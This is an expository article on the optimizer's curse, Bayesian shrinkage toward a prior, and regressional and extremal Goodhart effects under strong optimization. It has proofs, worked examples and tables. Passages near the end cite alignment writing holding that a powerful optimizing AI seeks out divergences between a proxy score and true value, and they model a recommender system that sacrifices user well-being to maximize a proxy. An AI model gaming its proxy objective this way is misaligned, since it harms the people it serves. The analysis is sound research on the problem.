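# Shrinkage toward a prior and extremal Goodhart under strong optimization

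## Background: proxies, selection and shrinkage

The best-scoring option on a list tends to be worse than its score indicates. The standard statistical correction, called shrinkage, moves each score toward the value the chooser expected beforehand, and moves noisier scores further. Decision theorists and AI alignment researchers disagree about whether this correction still works when the search for a high score becomes very strong.

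The target, V, is what the chooser wants but cannot observe directly when choosing. The proxy, U, is the measurable score or estimate the chooser uses instead. For a basketball scout who has only a list of heights, height is the proxy and ability is the target. Height correlates with ability and directly helps, so the scout does better picking from the tall end of the list than at random. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) points out, however, that the best player of the day was only 6′3″, and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), would be much further up the list, but his height was caused by a pituitary disorder and he needed leg braces to walk. A scout relying on the correlation between height and ability could choose either man. The seven-footer would be a reasonable pick, though overrated,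 and Wadlow would be a terrible one.

### The optimizer's curse

The overrating is a general effect of selection. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates it with three options that all have a true value of 0. An analyst estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased (right on average), and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so on average the analyst expects 0.85 and gets 0. This gap, the expected disappointment, is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If the estimates of three equally good investments have a standard deviation of $10 million, the expected disappointment is $8.5 million.

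The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of options grows, but at a diminishing rate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of around 2 for thirty options.

Equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. The disappointments they first published for this case were too small because of an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, replaced them. Some of the corrected values are:

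| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 at Δ = 1, less than half the correct figure. So the curse fades as the options move apart, but more slowly than the paper's figure implied.

None of this depends on the normal distribution. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

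U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the right one because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The last expression averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased and which option is b does not depend on the estimates. The first expression, the disappointment, therefore cannot be negative on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that makes the same argument, adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option.

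Errors that options share cause less bias in the estimate of the chosen option, because only errors that differ between options can affect which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser overestimates the chosen option on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the bias disappears.

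The winner's curse occurs wherever people select on measurements. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe it at Meta, where the randomized tests that lead to a product launch often have inflated effect estimates. They correct the estimates by shrinkage, using a prior derived from data, and report less bias than with existing methods.

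### Shrinkage toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimate U as evidence about V. The chooser starts with a prior, a probability distribution over V that describes their beliefs before seeing U. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed U to give the posterior, the distribution of V given U. The chooser then ranks options by the posterior mean, the expected value of V given U.

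With normal distributions this takes a few lines. Suppose that across options V has mean m and variance s², and that U = V + noise, where the noise is independent of V and has mean 0 and variance t². The posterior density of V is proportional to the prior density times the density of the observed U given V:

exp(−(V − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(U − V)²/2t²).

The combined exponent is quadratic in V, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean sits where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (V − m)/s² = (U − V)/t². Solving for V gives

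posterior mean = m + (U − m) · s²/(s² + t²).

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in U that comes from real differences in value. It is close to 1 when the noise is small, so the estimate barely changes. When the noise is much larger than the real differences, the fraction is close to 0 and the chooser's estimate ends up close to m.

If s = t = 1 and m = 0, the fraction is one half, so an estimate of 3 shrinks to 1.5. With three such options, the highest raw estimate averages about 1.20, and the option with that estimate is worth about 0.60 on average, which is exactly what halving the estimate gives. In the example where every option is worth 0, s is 0, so the fraction is 0 and every estimate correctly shrinks to 0.

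When every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage pulls all the estimates toward m by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. The chooser picks the same option but with a less optimistic forecast. This case best fits Gelman's (2026) remark in *The optimizer’s curse* that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of the chosen option's value, and that the decision itself may be perfectly good.

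When options have unequal noise, however, shrinkage can change their ranking. Again with m = 0 and s = 1, an option with an estimate of 3 and noise of standard deviation 2 has a fraction of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and a posterior mean of 0.6. An option with an estimate of 2 and noise of standard deviation 0.5 has a fraction of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and a posterior mean of 1.6, so it is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

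A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave a version with boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with its true number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. For one box the dice have a single side, so its label of 50 is exact. For nine others the dice have twenty sides, and the labels range from 36 to 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so choosing the box labeled 60, which looks best, yields 5 fewer coins than the box labeled 50 and 15 fewer than its own label.

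How much the chooser should have discounted the 60 depends on the prior. The noise is the difference between two twenty-sided dice, which has a standard deviation of about 8. If the chooser expects 45 coins in a typical box and treats the noise as normal, the 60 should still be a better choice than the certain 50 when the true contents vary from box to box with a standard deviation above roughly 6, and a worse choice when they vary less. The chooser cannot tell from the labels alone how much the contents vary.

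If the prior is correct, the posterior mean causes no disappointment on average, even for the top-ranked option. Ben-Haim asks where the chooser is supposed to get the distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the distribution that generates the true values. In the example of three worthless options, a chooser who wrongly assumes s = 1 will halve the top estimate, expect about 0.42 and still get 0, so the correction removes half the disappointment.

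### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. His observation became known as Goodhart's law, a name people now apply to almost any failure of a proxy under pressure. Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind these failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined them more precisely.

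Regressional Goodhart is the failure that the optimizer's curse exemplifies. Selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so where U is very high, V is predictably lower than U. No inexact proxy escapes it. Garrabrant nonetheless considers it by far the most benign of the four, because the option with the highest proxy value remains the best bet and a chooser who knows the exact relationship can calculate what to expect from it. The seven-footer belongs here. (The advice to take the highest proxy value presupposes equal noise, as the coin boxes show.)

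Wadlow's case is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which selecting hard on a proxy leads to options where its observed link with the target no longer holds. The ordinary range consists of the kinds of options on which people observed the link, and an option with an extreme proxy value may lie well outside it. Garrabrant's other example is the human taste for sugar. Sugar was correlated with nutrition and survival in an ancestral environment where it was scarce, but people who now pursue it without that limit become less healthy.

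He also gives a mathematical example in which U and V are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a circle around the origin are possible. If we draw several points and keep the one with the highest U, drawing more points at first increases both U and V. With enough points, though, the selected point lies close to the point on the circle where U is largest and V is 0.

For example, suppose the circle has radius 5, U and V each have a standard deviation of 1 before the cut, and their correlation is 0.8. In the ordinary range, the best prediction of V is then 0.8U, which would give 3.9 at U = 4.9. But a point inside the circle with U = 4.9 cannot have V above √(25 − 4.9²), which is about 1. The line V = 0.8U leaves the circle at about U = 3.9. Values that high turn up only once in tens of thousands of draws, so a person who had looked at a few hundred points would see no sign of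 the boundary. Without the circle, the line would hold for every U, and only regressional Goodhart would remain.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the chooser uses an approximation that is good only in the observed region. A typical example is a polynomial fit that drops the higher-order terms because they are tiny in the data. Suppose that V = U − 0.01U³ and that all the observed options have U between −2 and 2. The cubic term is then at most 0.08 in size, so V = U looks like an excellent model. A chooser who trusts it will push U as high as possible, but the true V peaks at about 3.8, when U is near 5.8, returns to 0 at U = 10 and is negative after that. The same relationship holds throughout, and a richer model could in principle have captured it.

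The other form is a change in regime, where the relationship differs from region to region. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, U equals V plus one constant up to a boundary and V plus another constant beyond it. They illustrate this with two examples about wind. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so high readings go with more damage than the pattern at lower readings would imply. The relation between wind speed and height above the ground also changes at the top of the atmospheric boundary layer, so someone who had learned it perfectly below that level could still be wrong above it.

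The remaining two types are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the target, as when a person who wants to be taller takes up basketball. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the chooser's reliance on the proxy for their own ends.

### Optimization strength

Regressional and extremal Goodhart respond differently to optimization strength, which is how far selection departs from ordinary options. The simplest measure of it is the number of candidates the chooser searches before keeping the best, as in the circle example. Manheim and Garrabrant instead use a threshold c. The chooser accepts only options whose proxy value is at least c, so a higher c means stronger selection.

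A more general measure is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is the average logarithm of the ratio between an option's probability after selection and its probability before, with each option weighted by its probability after selection. If one option in a hundred from the original distribution passes a threshold, and the chooser picks at random from those that pass, each of them becomes a hundred times more probable, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If one in a million passes, the divergence is about 13.8. The measure also applies to processes that never list their candidates, such as gradual training toward a higher score.

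In the normal model with s = t = 1, stronger optimization always raises the expected value of the chosen option, even though the disappointment also grows. That expected value is half the option's proxy value, however extreme the proxy value becomes. In the circle and cubic examples, stronger optimization raises the value up to a point and then lowers it.

The shrinkage formula uses the same m, s and t for all values of U. A scout whose records stop at seven feet can estimate all three and use them to compute a prediction for a man of 8′11″. A Bayesian can use a less crude model, with a prior that includes the possibility that very great height has a medical cause, or that the link between height and ability changes somewhere beyond the data. The posterior mean will then reflect those possibilities in proportion to their probability. The positions differ on whether a chooser who has seen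 only the ordinary range can have a prior good enough for the posterior mean to remain trustworthy on the options that strong optimization finds.

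## The case that a correct posterior leaves nothing to fix

On the Bayesian view, a chooser with the right prior needs no correction for having picked the option that looked best. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave the standard statement of this position in 1994, writing that "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, 2020). His reason is that a posterior already takes account of all the data. Which option looked best is a fact about the data, so learning it cannot change the posterior.

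Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, retells an example from the statistician Stephen Senn. The true effects of a set of drug compounds follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each compound's measured effect includes noise with variance 4. By the shrinkage formula, the posterior mean of a compound's effect is one fifth of its measured effect. This holds even for the compound with the largest measured effect, however many compounds there are.

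### The proof

Suppose the chooser has any number of options. Each option a has a true value V(a), and the prior covers all the ways these values might turn out. The data D consist of the proxy scores of all the options and anything else the chooser has observed. Bayes' rule yields a posterior mean for each option,

M(a) = E[V(a) | D],

and the chooser takes the option a* with the highest M.

The data determine every posterior mean, so they also determine which option a* is. Given D, a* is simply one particular option, and its expected value is its own posterior mean:

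E[V(a*) | D] = M(a*).

Averaging both sides over all the data sets that could arise gives

E[V(a*)] = E[M(a*)].

The left side is what the chooser gets on average, and the right side is what the chooser predicted. The argument does not depend on the number of options or the shape of the distributions. Before averaging, the equation holds for each data set separately, so the prediction is right on average even among cases where the winner had an extremely high score.

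Raw estimates lack this property, because being unbiased only makes them right on average for given true values. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation that the chooser knows the estimates but not the true values, so the expectations should be conditional on the estimates.

If the prior is correct, the adjusted estimates don't have the same problem as the original ones. M(a) is the average of V(a) given everything the chooser can see, so nothing in the data, including an option's rank, can be a reason to think M(a) is too high. This answers another commenter there, who objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem.

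Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also gives the highest expected value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this does at least as well on average as choosing the option with the highest raw estimate, and the same argument applies to any other rule that uses the same data. If a rule picks option b, its expected value is M(b), which cannot exceed M(a*). If it picks at random among several options, its expected value is a weighted average of their posterior means, which cannot exceed M(a*) either. So under the proof's assumptions, a chooser cannot do better on average by picking an option other than a*.

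*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example where choosing by posterior mean works much better than choosing by score. V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score U is either V + 10 or V − 10, with equal probability. A score of 11 then almost certainly means that V is 1, and a score of −7.5 that V is 2.5, so the option with the far lower score is better. With two options, choosing the higher posterior mean yields an average V of about 0.56, compared with about 0.28 for choosing the higher score.

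### Strong selection in the normal case

In the normal model with equal noise, shrinkage keeps the options in the same order, so picking the highest proxy value is the best policy at any optimization strength. With s = t = 1 and m = 0, the averages are:

| Candidates searched | Proxy value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

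The uncertainty about V does not grow as the search widens, because the standard deviation of V given U is about 0.71 for every value of U. An option with a proxy value of 6.88 therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being worth less than the average option.

A weak proxy is safe here too, but it takes many more candidates to get the same improvement. If U and V are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.1, the candidate with the highest U out of a million is on average about half a standard deviation above the mean in V. Getting a full standard deviation would take about 10²³ candidates.

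### Options where the proxy breaks

The proof does not require the posterior mean to rise with U, so it also covers extremal Goodhart. In Garrabrant's circle example, with radius 5 and a correlation of 0.8, a chooser who knows about the circle can include it in the prior. The posterior mean of V is still close to 0.8U for moderate scores, but it peaks at about 2.7 when U is near 3.65 and then falls to about 0.9 at U = 4.9. This chooser takes a point with U near 3.65 instead of the highest score, however many points there are, and so needs no separate rule against optimizing too hard.

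The chooser also doesn't have to know for certain where the proxy fails, as long as the probabilities are right. Suppose V = U in nine problems out of ten and V = U − 0.01U³ in the tenth, and measurements from the ordinary range are too coarse to distinguish the two cases. The posterior mean is then U − 0.001U³, which peaks at about 12.2 when U is near 18.3. The chooser takes that option and predicts 12.2. The actual result is 18.3 in nine problems out of ten and about −43 in the tenth, which averages 12.2.

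The guarantee is about averages, so it allows severe losses in a minority of cases. A Bayesian can reply that V already measures how bad those losses are. If a one-in-ten chance of the bad outcome were too high a risk for the likely gain, that outcome should have had a value below −43, and the chooser would have stopped earlier.

Critics of the Bayesian remedy accept the result but question whether anyone could have the distribution it requires. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, grants that if the true values come from the chooser's distribution, maximizing expected value is objectively the best strategy, and that this assumption "eliminates all types of Goodhart". Demski and Garrabrant write that a Bayesian solution to extremal Goodhart "addresses this concern in principle", if one trusts the distribution to reflect the possible risks well enough.

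### Shrinkage in practice

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which Muehlhauser posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2011, was an early popular statement of the remedy. He imagined Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell looking at an analysis that gave astronomical expected value to an intervention against existential risk from AI. Muehlhauser thought some skepticism would be justified and Karnofsky should combine the analysis with an appropriate prior. One commenter worried that it was not obvious what prior to use in such a case.

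When there are many similar options, a hierarchical model can get much of the prior from the data. It treats the prior's mean m and variance s² as unknowns and estimates them from all the options together. Suppose the noise has variance 1. If a thousand estimates have a variance close to 1, the noise accounts for almost all of their spread, so s must be near 0 and the estimates should shrink almost all the way to m. If their variance is close to 2, then s is near 1 and they should shrink about halfway to m.

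Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu used a hierarchical model on a related problem in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler, who also used one. In their problem, a decision-maker could face any of several situations and would have to choose between two options in each. Averaging the higher estimated payoff from each situation overstates the value of the whole plan. Gelman, Rogard and Lu proposed two corrections, the hierarchical model and a bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to estimate the bias.

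Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage first on 10,000 simulated experiments. They drew the true effects from a normal distribution, used the same distribution as the prior, and kept only the experiments whose estimates passed a significance test. Wherever they set the threshold, the raw estimates from these experiments were too high on average, while the shrunk estimates were right on average.

They then used 167 real experiments at Meta, each with about 940 units (such as users, advertisers or clusters of them). Meta had repeated each of these experiments with the same treatment on a new sample, so the repeat could stand in for the truth. Effects were ratios of the treated group's average to the control group's. The average distance from the repeat result was:

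| Method | Average error × 1,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | – |
| Shrinkage with one common prior | 1.121 | 12% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 21% |

The repeats are noisy themselves, so even perfect estimates would have left some error, and the percentages probably understate the improvement.

The hybrid method makes the prior variance larger for experiments with larger estimates. If the noise variance and the common prior variance are both 1 and the prior mean is 0, the common prior halves every estimate, while the hybrid method turns 1 into 0.33 and 10 into 9.6. The hybrid method did better because some of Meta's experiments had effects much larger than a normal prior allows for, and the common prior shrank these too much. In simulations where the true effects had very heavy tails, the common prior did worse than no correction.

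Neither prior was exactly correct for the Meta data, so shrinkage can help even when the proof's conditions are not met. But the experiments tested a company's product changes, and each repeat tested the same change again. They are good evidence for shrinkage within the ordinary range, but were not designed to test it outside that range.

### What the proof requires

The proof needs a correct prior because both sides of the equation must average over the same distribution. If we compute both averages from the chooser's own beliefs, the equation is always true, but this means only that coherent choosers never expect to be disappointed. For the equation to hold in actual results, the prior must match the distribution the true values come from.

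This is a stronger condition than realizability, the assumption that at least one hypothesis in the prior is true. Suppose the chooser in the cubic example gives the cubic relationship a 1% probability when it occurs in 10% of problems. Both hypotheses are in the prior, so realizability holds whichever is true. But the posterior mean now peaks when U is near 58, where the chooser predicts about 38 and gets about −135 on average.

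A wrong prior can also look accurate until you select among the results. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true effects, most of them small, measured each with noise, and computed intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely, the intervals contained 95.1% of all effects. But among the 932 effects that stood out enough to count as discoveries, they contained only 610, or 65%. With the correct prior, they contained 888 of the 932, or 95%.

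The posterior must also be based on all the evidence. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) distinguishes a posterior based only on the winner's own estimate from one based on all the estimates, and only the second is certain to be free of selection bias. The two are the same in Senn's example because the compounds are unrelated. They can differ if, for example, ten compounds belong to one class and half the prior variance comes from an effect the whole class shares. If the best of these compounds has a measured effect of 5, its posterior mean is 1 based on that figure alone. Based on all ten measured effects, it is 0.56 if they average 0 and 1.49 if they average 2.

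A correct posterior accounts for how the data were produced. Mudd and colleagues argue that a company needs no adjustment for selection if it tests many different changes and launches the ones that pass, but does need one if it tests a single change many times and counts only the tests that pass. Yekutieli calculates how much this can change an estimate when V and the noise both have variance 1 and only positive scores count. If each option is measured once, a score of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.5. If each option is instead measured repeatedly until its score is positive, the same score gives a posterior mean of 0.10.

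Finally, the chooser has to compute the posterior means exactly, which Demski and Garrabrant point out is very often intractable in the cases that matter. A chooser who maximizes approximate posterior means faces the optimizer's curse again. If a million options have equal posterior means and the computation adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen option's computed value exceeds its posterior mean by about 0.49 on average.

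## The argument that shrinkage fails outside the range where it was fitted

The guarantee for posterior means holds only if the prior is right about the options the chooser ends up picking. People often estimate the prior and the noise from past cases where they could compare scores with results, and most of those cases are ordinary. Critics of the Bayesian remedy argue that a strong search leads the chooser to options unlike those cases.

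### The argument in steps

1. The chooser learns how much to shrink from ordinary cases.
2. The chooser applies that correction to every option.
3. Strong optimization selects options that are rare or absent among the ordinary cases.
4. The link between proxy and target may be different for those options.
5. So the corrected estimate of the selected option can be wrong by any amount.

The first two premises describe a procedure that a given chooser may or may not in fact follow. Anyone who fits m, s and t once and then uses the shrinkage formula everywhere follows it, but a Bayesian whose prior allows the link to change at high scores does not, because the correction then varies with the score.

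Premise 3 is partly mathematical. Suppose the chooser has observed k options and now searches n new ones from the same continuous distribution. All n + k options are equally likely to have the highest score, so a new one has it with probability n/(n + k), whatever the shape of the distribution. After 1,000 observations, a search of 100 new options beats every previous score 9% of the time, and a search of a million does so 99.9% of the time. It is an empirical question whether the new winner also differs in kind from the earlier options, as Wadlow would from the men on the scout's list, or only scores slightly higher.

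Premise 4 is only that the link may differ, which is hard to deny as a point of logic. Observations below a certain score are compatible with any values above it, unless the chooser assumes something that connects the two regions. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. How often the link does differ is an empirical question. One reason to expect trouble, according to Manheim and Garrabrant, is that people usually model a complex system from observations made before anyone optimized it.

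The conclusion then follows mathematically, provided nothing limits V. If the chooser knows that V lies between 0 and 100, no estimate in that range can be off by more than 100. The error could also go in either direction, since the unfamiliar options could turn out better than predicted. The five steps therefore show that the fitted correction is unreliable for the selected option, but showing that the option will be bad takes a further argument about what contributes to high scores.

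### An example with a break at U = 6

Suppose that V and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, so that the shrunk estimate is U/2. Options with U above 6 are the exception. They belong to another kind, and each of them is worth −10. (This is a change in regime, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.)

U is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. A score of 6 is 4.24 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1.1 options in 100,000 score higher. A chooser who observes both U and V for 1,000 ordinary options has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of these bad options. The chance reaches 50% at about 63,000 options.

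In the other 99% of cases, the data look exactly as they would if the link held everywhere. A line fitted to them will usually have a slope between 0.47 and 0.53, close to the correct 0.5. If one bad option does turn up among the 1,000, it lowers the fitted slope only to about 0.46, although a chooser who plots the data would surely notice a point at −10.

Now the chooser searches for a high score. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 100 this is 2.50, and multiplying by √2 gives an average winning score of about 3.5. For a million options the winning score averages about 6.9, as in the earlier normal example. The results for searches of different sizes are:

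| Candidates searched | Winner's score U | Predicted value U/2 | Chance that U is above 6 | True value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 67% | −5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | over 99.9% | −10.0 |

With 100 candidates, the prediction is right. The average true value peaks at about 2.2 with about 1,500 candidates and then falls sharply, while the predicted value keeps rising. Someone who saw only the predictions would have good reason to search through even more candidates.

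Averaged over all options, the estimate U/2 is too high by only about 0.00015, and the correlation between U and V is 0.706 instead of 0.707. People would normally check these figures before trusting a proxy, and both are very close to what they should be. But when a search selects one option from a million, the estimate for that option is too high by 13.4.

Demski makes the general point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* using calibration, which he takes to require that the estimates can't be systematically corrected up or down. Recalibrating against results goes a long way toward solving regressional Goodhart, because a learner that has seen many estimates of a certain size turn out too high won't accept the next one at face value. But this requires many such cases, so extreme values that the learner has rarely seen remain a concern.

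### Why shrinking the estimate does not change the choice

When all options have equal noise, shrinkage leaves them in the same order. The winner among a million has a score of about 6.9. A chooser who takes scores at face value expects 6.9, one who shrinks by half expects 3.4, and one who shrinks by nine tenths expects 0.7. All three pick this option and get −10. Any correction that always gives a higher estimate to a higher score leads to the same choice and the same result.

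A Bayes estimate normally removes predictable disappointment, even when, as Demski and Garrabrant note, it does not lead to a better choice. Here shrinkage does not remove the disappointment, because it only moves the estimate toward m, which is 0. A score above average therefore always leads to a prediction above average, and no amount of shrinkage can turn 6.9 into −10. To reach −10, the estimates would have to fall again at high scores, and nothing in the 1,000 ordinary observations suggests that they should.

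A lower forecast can still change a decision when the chooser has an alternative outside the ranking. If a guaranteed 5 were available, the person who expects 6.9 would turn it down, while the person who expects 3.4 would take it and avoid the loss. The lower forecast changes the decision only if the alternative is worth between 3.4 and 6.9. If the alternative were a guaranteed 3, both would turn it down and get −10.

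Shrinkage could also help if the chooser knew that scores above 6 were much noisier than others. If the chooser believed that the noise there had a standard deviation of 10, the shrinkage fraction for those options would be 1/101, and the winner's estimate would drop below 0.1. The chooser would then prefer an option just below 6, which has a predicted and true value of about 3. That would be a very good result, but the chooser estimated the noise from ordinary options and has no evidence that it differs above 6. Such evidence would provide most of the information that, according to the argument, the chooser lacks.

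### Why a search would find the break

The example concentrates the bad options at the high proxy scores that the search selects. Suppose bad options were just as common overall, at 1.1 in 100,000, but made up the same fraction of options at every score. The highest-scoring of a million options would then be bad only 1.1 times in 100,000, and the chooser could safely ignore the risk. So the argument needs a reason why bad options should be concentrated at high scores.

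Garrabrant argues that patterns tend to break at simple boundaries, and that a very high value of U is one. His sampling model with the circle shows one way this can happen. After enough draws, the kind of point selected stops depending on the correlation and depends on the edge of the circle instead.

With a radius of 5 and a correlation of 0.8, as before, the winning point's V peaks at about 2.7 after roughly ten thousand draws and then falls slowly. After a million draws, the winner typically has U near 4.2 and V near 2.4, where the straight line predicts 3.4. V would fall to about 1 only after tens of trillions of draws, because the boundary that weakens the link between U and V also makes the highest scores extremely rare. Even at the far end of the circle, V is 0, which is no worse than an average option. The model therefore supports the claim that a strong enough search reaches the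 boundary, but the damage is much milder and slower than in the example with the break at 6.

Another reason is that a search for high scores also selects for errors that raise scores. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI value alignment, states that a powerful agent optimizing U "will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V". This also gives the direction of the error, which the five steps left open. Unfamiliar options may be better or worse than their scores suggest, but the search favors the overrated ones, as with the optimizer's curse.

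The *AISC team report*, on a 2023 project at the research program AI Safety Camp, illustrates this with a simulation. The simulation mixes safe actions, whose proxy values correlate with their true values, with unsafe actions, whose proxy values give almost no information about their true values. As the proxy value becomes extreme, the expected true value falls.

A variant of the earlier example shows how strong the effect can be. One option in 100,000 is broken, meaning that it is worth −10 and its score U is random, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Ordinary options have scores with a standard deviation of 1.41 and the usual link between score and value. Although the example sets no cutoff score above which this link fails, broken options make up about 9% of all options with U above 6, about two thirds of those above 7 and nearly all of those above 8.

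This happens because the scores of the broken options are more spread out. If they had the same spread as ordinary scores, broken options would remain one in 100,000 at every level of U, and searching harder would not make them more likely to be chosen. How much a search favors errors therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, especially on how heavy their tails are.

The same selection applies to corrected estimates. The AISC team points out that optimal actions usually lie away from the regions where the designers have much data about true values, so the chooser has to rely heavily on prior information about the proxy's reliability. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether any prior can anticipate the problems with proposals that have been highly optimized to look good to that prior. They think a human's judgment certainly couldn't be trusted under those conditions.

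### Proxies that leave something out

Both of these reasons concern which options a search will pick from a given set. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives another reason, which applies when the optimizer changes the world step by step. In the paper's model, a state of the world has several attributes that people value, and V increases with each of them. The proxy U increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

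Their example is a content recommendation platform. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers use the sum of those two as U.

Suppose, for example, that the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, and that no attribute can go below 0. The squares of these values add up to 80, which leaves some attention to spare. The system raises revenue and engagement equally, first by using the spare attention and then by taking equally from diversity and well-being.

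| Proxy U (revenue + engagement) | Diversity + well-being | Target V |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.5 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 12.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 14.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

Until U reaches about 7.5, V equals U + 12 exactly. Someone who learned the relationship in that range would predict a V of 26.1 at the highest possible U, but the true value is 14.1, which is lower than at the start. V falls fastest over the last 1% of the increase in U, dropping by about 1.6 units. The example contains no noise, so shrinkage has nothing to correct.

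Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that if the process settles at a state that maximizes U, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that U counts. That would increase U, so the original state could not have maximized it.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), points out that this proof requires only the proxy, not V, to increase with the attributes it counts. The proof therefore also covers a chooser who wants x but measures y because the two are correlated. If x and y compete for resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum, however strong the correlation was beforehand. Neth proposes this as an explanation for why correlations disappear under optimization.

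Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of value v, the feasible states worth at least v form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or worth less than v. The condition holds exactly when, for every v and every proxy that omits an attribute, maximizing the proxy leads to a value of v or less, as long as the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Optimization itself can therefore produce the "any amount" in step 5.

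Applying the theorem requires the factual claims that the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones and can fall far enough to matter.

### When maximizing the proxy does no harm

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum does not always cause a loss, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, which cannot be negative and cannot add up to more than 5. The target is V = x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximizing y drives x to 0, as the theorem implies, but it also gives the highest possible V, 10. Each unit of y adds twice as much to V as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the limit of 5, so nothing is lost by ignoring x.

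The minimum can also prevent a loss even when the unlimited-loss condition holds. In another of Neth's examples, V is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can be negative, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x brings x to about 4.25 and y to 0, so V ends at about 4.25. If both features start at 3, V falls from 6. If both start at 2, V rises from 4, though it remains far below the best possible value of about 6.6.

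Neth concludes that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee harm when the minimum is not low enough. He also considers it too strong, because it can never hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail in such a world too. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both are true, fully optimizing the proxy must leave the chooser worse off than doing nothing.

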